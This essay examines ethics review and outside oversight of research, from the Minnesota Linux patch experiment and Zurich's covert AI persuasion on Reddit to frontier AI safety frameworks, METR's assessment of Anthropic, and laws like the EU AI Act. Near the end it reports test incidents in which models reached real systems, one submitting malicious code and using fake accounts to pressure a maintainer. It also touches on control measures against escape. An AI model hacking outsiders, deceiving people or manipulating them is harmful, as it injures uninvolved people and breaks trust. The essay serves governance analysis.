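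In April 2021 another member of the group sent in more faulty changes. The researchers said these came from a new bug-finding tool, but a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, thought they were another experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. Linux developers then rechecked 435 of the university's earlier contributions, judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing.

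The board may have read its rules correctly, since the researchers were studying a process, not any particular maintainer. But people carried out that process, and the experiment depended on deceiving them. Each maintainer lost only a little time, though the developers spent much more on the recheck.

Wu and Lu could have avoided most of this by asking a few senior Linux developers for permission, without warning the maintainers who would handle the changes. Similarly, when a company hires someone to test its security, a manager normally knows about the test even if the guards don't.

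### The University of Zurich and Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some came from invented characters, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts to help tailor the argument. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

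An ethics committee at the university considered the plan in 2024 and warned the researchers that the project would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers ignored part of this advice. According to the forum's moderators, they also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The committee's opinion was only advisory, so the committee couldn't have stopped them.

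The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because its findings were important and its risks minimal. One of the experiment's invented personas was a rape survivor, and a real survivor who had confided in that persona might have judged the risks differently. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers agreed not to publish, and the university promised stricter review in future.

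### Absent review and failed review

Of the three cases people often cite as evidence that computing needs more ethics review, only Facebook's experiment had no board with authority over it. The University of Minnesota had a board, but the researchers consulted it too late, and it then decided the study was outside its remit. Zurich's committee saw the plan in advance and identified the main problems, but had no power to make the researchers fix them.

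Different changes would have helped in each case. Extending the law to companies would have put Facebook's experiment before a board but made no difference in Zurich. The Zurich committee needed a veto, and somebody needed to check that the researchers were following the plan it had seen. At Minnesota, somebody other than the researchers should have decided before the study began whether the board needed to see it. Even then, the board would have needed a broader idea of who counts as a subject.

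### The Menlo Report and conference rules

Security researchers had known for years that they could harm people who weren't their subjects. For example, a team that seizes control of a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have secretly taken over) to study it might crash machines whose owners don't know about the infection. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report to computing and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under the report, researchers should identify everyone a study could affect, including the owners and users of the systems involved, so it clearly covers the Linux maintainers.

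The Menlo Report is only guidance and did not create an ethics board. A researcher can follow it and still be the only person who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Conferences have more power, because computer scientists build their careers by publishing at them. According to Prunkl and colleagues, several networking conferences require prior approval from a review board for research on users or their data, and may also assess the ethics themselves. In practice they rarely reject papers on ethical grounds.

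In 2015, one of these conferences, SIGCOMM, had to decide whether to publish a study of internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites were blocked, so someone in a repressive country could have appeared to be trying to visit a banned site. Review boards at the researchers' universities had concluded that this wasn't human subjects research. After a long debate, the conference published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were paying attention, but also that community review works less well when the community hasn't agreed on its norms.

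SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on how people interact with computers, has a research ethics committee that gives advice when a paper submitted to a conference raises an ethical problem. The conference's organisers decide what to do with the advice. USENIX Security, a major security conference, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work since 2025 and can reject papers on ethical grounds.

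The largest experiment of this kind took place at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. In 2020 it began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harm to society. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so very few authors faced consequences. But the figures don't show how many papers worried the reviewers, because weaker papers didn't go to the advisers.

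Researchers may not be able to describe such effects well by themselves. In a British experiment that Prunkl and colleagues discuss, nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed only fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

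Conference review usually happens after the researchers have finished the experiment, so a programme committee that rejects the paper can't restore the time a Linux maintainer lost to it. Rejection may still deter the next team, but not a company that never intended to publish.

### Review inside companies

Some companies review research before it starts. Microsoft set up a research ethics programme in 2013, which Bernstein and colleagues admire because it considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Google DeepMind has a committee for research on human behaviour. It reviews studies in which, for example, paid participants talk to an AI model or rate its answers. (Approving the training or release of a frontier model is a separate matter.)

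A committee like this can be outside the project and able to stop it. It is less clearly independent, because the company appoints it and benefits from the research. That may not matter much when the committee reviews a small study with paid volunteers, since the company loses little from a refusal. The committee's independence would be tested much more if a refusal would delay an important product.

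Companies could still review projects that no law covers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest making review a condition of something researchers need, such as permission to hire an intern or a new staff member. Managers would then be unlikely to forget the review.

### Authors who decide that review is unnecessary

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors that includes a question about whether they obtained ethics approval for any research on human subjects. The checklist leaves much to authors' judgment, as one recent paper shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested how well ten AI models could plan simulated chemistry experiments. Other AI models scored the reasoning, and two colleagues with expertise in chemistry scored 60 samples as a check.

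The authors did not obtain any ethics review. They answered "N/A" to the question about ethics approval, explaining that they had "considered formal ethics review unnecessary" because two unpaid labmates had volunteered to assess the output of AI models.

They were very probably right, because the study was about the models and reading what an AI wrote about catalysts is not dangerous. The only real concern is that a junior lab member may find it awkward to refuse a colleague's request. The checklist also cites the NeurIPS ethics code's requirement to pay workers at least the minimum wage, so the researchers had to decide whether their labmates counted as workers.

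But a team that had badly misjudged a riskier study could have given the same answer. Wu and Lu, who sincerely believed they weren't doing research on people, could have ticked the same box. The checklist does make authors disclose their reasoning so that a reviewer can challenge it, but only after the study is over, and the reviewer has only the authors' description to go on.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious approach. They built the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments on a computer and writes up the results. In 2025, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference, to test whether the papers could pass peer review.

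The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study, presumably because the workshop's peer reviewers were in effect its subjects. They would spend time on papers no human had written, and the team would study their verdicts. The team also got permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. The team had decided in advance to withdraw its papers whatever happened. One scored well enough that the organisers would very likely have accepted it, and the team withdrew it as planned.

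Like the experiments in Minnesota and Zurich, this one depended on people not knowing exactly what they were looking at. But the reviewers knew an experiment was going on, and the people in charge had agreed to it. The experiment still produced a clear result, so such precautions don't seem to make this kind of research impossible.

The approval covered much less than the technology's possible effects. A board can make sure that a few dozen workshop reviewers are treated fairly without considering whether a machine that writes papers would be good for the world. Yamada and colleagues warn that automated research systems could overwhelm peer review or carry out dangerous experiments, and they have released their system's code for anyone to use.

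### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues designed a process to address those wider effects while a project can still change. They argue that ordinary boards leave out risks to society, voluntary guidelines affect only the researchers who choose to use them, and conferences intervene too late. Because university researchers nearly always need funding, Bernstein and colleagues persuaded a Stanford institute that funds AI research to withhold each grant until the researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

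Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one. One of them knows the field, and the other might be a historian or a philosopher. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some straight away and asks the other teams to respond to its concerns. If a team can't find an acceptable way to address them, the panel can recommend against the grant, though the institute makes the final decision.

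In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which is a small but clear example of how a conflict of interest can distort self-justification. The organisers therefore started to require a plan for dealing with each risk.

One team proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those easiest to engage, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups of students and to consult experts on educational equity.

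In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six of the large teams and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and three of the small ones had to do so more than once. It eventually supported all 41. For the 35 small grants, Bernstein and colleagues counted how many proposals had each kind of problem raised by the applicants, and how many had it newly raised by the panel:

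| Problem | Raised by applicants | Newly raised by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ordinary review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel pointed out at least one new problem in 26 of the 35 proposals. This is probably the best evidence that the review adds something, because it doesn't depend on whether researchers enjoyed the process. But the new problems weren't necessarily all serious, and the panel cleared many of these proposals without asking for a response.

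Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those the panel hadn't asked to respond would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. The figure was only slightly higher, at 67%, among those who had to respond to the panel, so perhaps much of the benefit comes from having to write the statement at all. One engineer recalled a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

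The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, and two of these described major changes. One was thinking of rebuilding a whole project around privacy. Another six expected the review to affect their work later.

These results come from the people who designed the ESR, though they brought in other researchers to do the interviews. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure participants' attitudes beforehand. Some participants had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most researchers. The results also don't show whether the projects went on to do less harm, which would take years to find out and might be impossible to measure.

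The board supported every proposal, which is hard to interpret. Its purpose was to improve projects, and it may have improved them enough that it had no reason to refuse any. But at least one member wanted to veto several projects, and some of the promises the board accepted were weak. For example, one team was developing a sensor that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The board was eventually satisfied when the researchers agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in all their papers, but this is unlikely to deter such an employer.

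The ESR gets its power from the grant. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers who don't like the decision can look for money elsewhere. For the same reason, it can't stop a dangerous project that has another source of funding. The panel also had no members from the communities that the research might affect, which its designers call an obvious limitation.

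Most of the researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal, but several wanted this to be a last resort. One medical researcher asked how much authority the panel should have if it suffers no consequences when a project it has approved goes wrong. The question applies to most review boards, but is more pressing for a new one that has no law or long record to justify its authority.

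After the first year, the institute continued the ESR and kept asking grant applicants for statements. Researchers had asked for more guidance, so the second year's instructions listed common problems and ways to address them. Other Stanford programmes, in fields such as sustainability and bioengineering, were also interested in the ESR. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals, which would help if the number grew from 40 to 400. They hoped other universities would copy the process, but each would need a funder willing to hold back its money and professors willing to do the reading.

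### WHO's recommendations for AI health research

Health research has the most developed system of ethics review, but AI causes problems there too. A report on the subject, announced on 21 September (WHO, 2026), covers research that uses AI to analyse health data, uses AI as a tool for other tasks, or tests AI products on people.

WHO thinks ethics committees often review AI research too early. A committee reviews the plan, but bias may not appear until researchers have trained the system, and a dataset may acquire new uses halfway through the study. Committees are supposed to keep monitoring studies after approving them, but often lack the resources to do so. A commercial product can follow the research in as little as 12 months.

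One of WHO's examples is a model that a large American supplier of electronic health records built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals used it before independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputed these findings but later released a new version. An ethics committee could have asked for a test in another hospital before the product spread, even if it might not have predicted the failure from a research plan.

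WHO offers "considerations" with no legal force. It suggests that institutions give committees more money and training, and members who understand AI. Countries with little AI health research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one. Committees could ask researchers to assess the project's risks, the data behind the system and its likely effects on society, including its carbon and water footprint. American boards would have difficulty considering the effects on society, since under the Common Rule they should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

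WHO also discusses whether AI could help the committees themselves. It cites a study in which four general-purpose language models gave suitable advice about informed consent but were worse at identifying risks to participants. The models would therefore be more useful for checking forms, which committees already do a lot of, than for assessing risk, which is the committees' most important judgment.

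WHO would prefer ethics committees to share the work with funders, journals, regulators, the bodies that control access to health data, and perhaps new committees, rather than review everything themselves. Many studies that are exempt from review still raise ethical concerns, but AI lets researchers produce studies so quickly that a wider remit could overwhelm the committees. Sharing the work is a sensible use of the powers that existing bodies already have. A funder can withhold money, as at Stanford, and a data access committee can withhold patients' records. But if several bodies each check part of a project, each may assume that another has asked whether the project should go ahead at all.

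It is also least effective for companies that have their own money and data and don't need to publish. WHO wants these companies to fully disclose the information that committees need. It also wants governments to ensure that companies' internal committees, and the private committees they pay, exercise independent judgment. But it acknowledges that AI health research conducted entirely within the private sector may get no independent review in some countries.

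## Who approves the risks that AI companies take?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training or releasing one can endanger people who have never used it, for example if it helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. To decide whether to take that risk, companies rely on safety frameworks, documents they write themselves that state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Company committees that review studies on people, such as Google DeepMind's, don't make that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one.

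### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI promises not to release it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

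In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also said it was rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

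OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released it with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged that Astra had met it. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

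That committee is the nearest thing in the process to an outside check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's rules would otherwise allow it. But the committee's members are directors of OpenAI's parent organisation, and nobody appointed them to represent the hospital.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decided whether the safeguards were good enough. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors, but it doesn't approve individual models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, a governance body within the company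 must judge the case for its safety adequate before the model's general release.

A company that writes its own rules can also change them when they become inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending. OpenAI's rewrite in August may well have made its rules stricter, but OpenAI could change them itself, whereas a university researcher can't rewrite the Common Rule when a study fails its test.

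### Thresholds without a limit on risk

A threshold like "Critical" marks the point at which a company needs more safeguards, but not how much danger may remain once they are in place. The company also needs a risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues define as the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. For instance, a company might promise to keep the yearly chance that its models cause a thousand deaths below one in 10,000. Outsiders could then argue about whether that limit was too high, and would notice if the company later raised it.

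Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Many frameworks use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

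Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal used as the grading standard. A company could fairly argue that nobody has enough data to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe reliably. Medical research review boards also work without a numerical limit, but their members are supposed to have no stake in the study, whereas a company that decides what "acceptable" means also earns money if it sells the model.

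Several companies measure the risk of a model relative to what competitors already offer. This makes some sense, because a second model that can help hackers adds less danger than the first. But the comparison can let standards slip across the industry. If each new model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale, no single release would add much risk, but after ten releases the newest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10).

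Outside ratings at least let the public compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A failing grade may embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has taken the most thorough outside look at a frontier AI company so far. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If so, each model helps build the next, and the company may have less time to notice a danger and respond to it.

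A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

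Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had put it in its own rules. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version of the policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

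According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Its private report put the central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. With so much uncertainty, 1.97 is practically the same as the threshold of two, but a company that wants to carry on has an obvious reason to treat the difference as meaningful.

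METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was writing personally, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. It had already said it might do so imminently, so METR's report may not have changed its mind.

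Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

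Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing information that speeds up AI progress might worsen the risk METR was studying. But it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and a government body could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to do this, by subpoena if necessary.

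METR was outside the project and has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR access again afterwards. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has to worry about losing it, and METR also accepts free use of models from the companies it evaluates.

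In October Anthropic began giving a team from the evaluator METR access like an employee's, but METR had no power to stop Anthropic from training or using a model. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. Its evaluators should not own shares in it, and they publish their conclusions. These arrangements make the company's self-justification easier to criticise, though Anthropic still decides how to respond.

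### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has put more emphasis on formal review by its own staff. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new AI abilities are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft or a reactor.

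OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Writing a safety case can improve a decision even if no outsider reads it, because an engineer who has to explain in writing why a model can't escape may discover that the explanation doesn't work. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review seems to have helped researchers partly in this way.

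But in the nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case and a separate body accepts or rejects it. A British nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which can withhold permission if it finds the argument weak. OpenAI has adopted the safety case, but its own staff review it instead of a regulator. These reviewers may be excellent, and they can see the kind of evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. But they work for a company that loses money and falls behind its rivals whenever they refuse approval.

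### What the law requires

Two laws already make companies do part of this work. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

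| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
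| Official approval before release | Not required | Not required |
| Power to remove a model | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None in the act |

A company can show that it complies with the EU's rules by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework setting out which risks they will accept, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The company still judges the risks first, but the Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model and overrule the company later.

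That power is the closest thing to a public veto on a frontier model. It works well against a dangerous product that a company can switch off, but it would be much less useful if someone had already copied the model, or if the danger arose in an American laboratory before the company offered anything in Europe.

California's law lets the state enforce a company's promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework. The law may also reward vagueness, because a company is less likely to violate its framework if it promises little. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

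OpenAI responded to both laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing its most serious risks, and the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to the legal requirements. The new document covers released models and, in some cases, models used only by staff, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

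Congress hasn't passed a comparable national law. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give them a veto. An American company may therefore train and release a frontier model without asking any public body for permission first, unless a more general law prevents it.

### Boards that companies create for themselves

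If the law doesn't provide an outside board, a company can set one up. In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, before it had met. The council could only have advised Google, which chose its members and could close it at will.

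Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. Bad publicity stopped the drones, at least for a time, after the board's formal vote had failed to. But each member can resign only once, and resigning works only if journalists care enough to cover it.

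Meta gave its Oversight Board real power over a narrow subject. The board hears appeals about whether posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up, and Meta must carry out its decisions unless that would break the law. Meta put the board's funding into a trust and can't take it back, so an unwelcome ruling doesn't immediately threaten anyone's salary. The board also publishes the reasons for its decisions, unlike most American review boards. It does rather well by the standard of fair procedure that Sheehan and colleagues set.

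But the board rules on posts that are already published. Its advice on Meta's general policies doesn't bind the company, and the board doesn't approve products or AI models. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily.

A board like this could have the right to refuse a frontier model. If a company publicly promises to obey its board, it ought to stop when the board says no, just as it ought to keep other promises. But a company can't give its board the right to approve exposing strangers to a danger, because the company never had the right to expose them. The most a company can create on its own is a board with the power to refuse, which would still be useful if the board's funding were secure and the company couldn't dismiss its members.

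### Tests that reached other people's systems

Companies and governments test how well models can hack because they need to know how dangerous the models are. In 2026 several of these tests affected the systems of people who had nothing to do with them. One involved an unreleased OpenAI model. METR, which later investigated it, calls it the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet.

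The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

Like the Linux developers who received flawed code from the University of Minnesota, the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. The Minnesota researchers deceived people on purpose, whereas the institute did not mean its test to reach anyone. An ordinary review board might have missed both tests, since it would probably have classed them as studies of software.

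Neither the EU's law nor California's requires outside approval for a test like this, so the organisations running it decide whether to go ahead. Their staff may have thought hard about outsiders, but nobody representing those outsiders could veto the test. METR's investigation could help establish what went wrong at OpenAI, though only after the event.

The British case is the most instructive, because the institute seems to be the kind of outside body that critics of self-regulation want, yet its own tests also need outside review. It is independent of Anthropic and answers to an elected government, so it is well placed to judge Anthropic's models. But when it runs a test itself, its staff naturally want to find out what the model can do, and that can distort their view of the risk as it would for any other researcher. Somebody from another part of government could have reviewed the plan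 and asked whether the test needed a connection to the outside world.

Such a review could delay or prevent some tests, and a dangerous ability that nobody tests for may go unnoticed until a criminal finds it. If every test had to wait two months, companies would release some models before the results were ready. Requiring a second opinion only for tests that could affect real systems would leave most testing as fast as it is now.

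### Expertise and democratic authority

The companies have a reasonable case for acting on their own judgment, because they built the models and know far more about them than anyone else. METR needed 11 weeks, internal data and explanations from Anthropic's own researchers to reach an estimate that still ranges from 1.3 to 3. A legislature would be slower, and most of its members would understand less. A company can also argue that if it stops alone, less careful competitors will build the same thing.

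Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that this kind of answer confuses openness with authority. Abiri's subject is the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, so the argument doesn't directly address limits on risk. Abiri praises the document as serious and unusually transparent. But a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model that people in dozens of countries use, and Abiri argues that publishing the choice doesn't make the company accountable to the people it affects.

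The argument also applies well to risk. A published framework lets the hospital's managers read which dangers OpenAI is prepared to accept on their behalf, but they can't change the framework or appeal against it, and nobody asked them to agree to it. The case is arguably stronger for risk than for values, because a user who dislikes Claude's values can choose another model, while the hospital can't opt out of the risk of being hacked.

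The companies' expertise answers only part of this question. Anthropic may know best how fast its research is going, as a virologist may know best how a strain behaves. But a skilled engineer has no special authority on how much danger strangers should bear for the sake of better AI. Competition doesn't settle that either. If every company reasons that another would go ahead anyway, the most optimistic one sets the pace, as in the unilateralist's curse, with a financial incentive as well.

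Abiri also argues that companies could consult the public if they wanted to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, to suggest principles for an AI model. The public's list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

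The experiment proves less than Abiri suggests. Two lists can differ by half without conflicting, since one may cover topics the other leaves out. A thousand Americans also have no authority to speak for users in Kenya or Japan, and answering a company's survey isn't the same as having a vote. But the experiment does suggest that a company's staff and the public don't necessarily care about the same things, so the staff can't assume they are deciding as the public would.

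Letting a government decide also has dangers, as one of Abiri's own examples shows. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. Many people will think Anthropic had the stronger case, although the department answered to an elected president. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that such a question shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage. Abiri is right, but the alternative requires legislatures and courts that can restrain governments as well as companies, and a department that wants to buy the model is poorly placed to do their job.

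AI companies no longer claim that their own rules are enough. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it would like all companies to be required to do. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and supports California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. The companies' motives may be mixed, since mandatory rules also protect a careful company from being undercut. But a company that asks for such rules has largely given up the argument that its expertise entitles it to decide alone.

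## What could an outside authority over AI development look like?

The mandatory rules that AI companies now ask for could require as little as filing a form, or could create an agency that can stop a training run. Their effect would depend largely on what triggers a review, who sits on the reviewing body, what evidence its members see, whether they can refuse approval, and who hears appeals.

An outside authority could work like an institutional review board, but these boards mainly protect the people enrolled in a study, and a dangerous AI model can harm people who have never heard of it. Other fields have reviewed risks to bystanders for decades, with mixed results.

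### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg put the experiment off after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of genetic engineering until they understood the dangers better.

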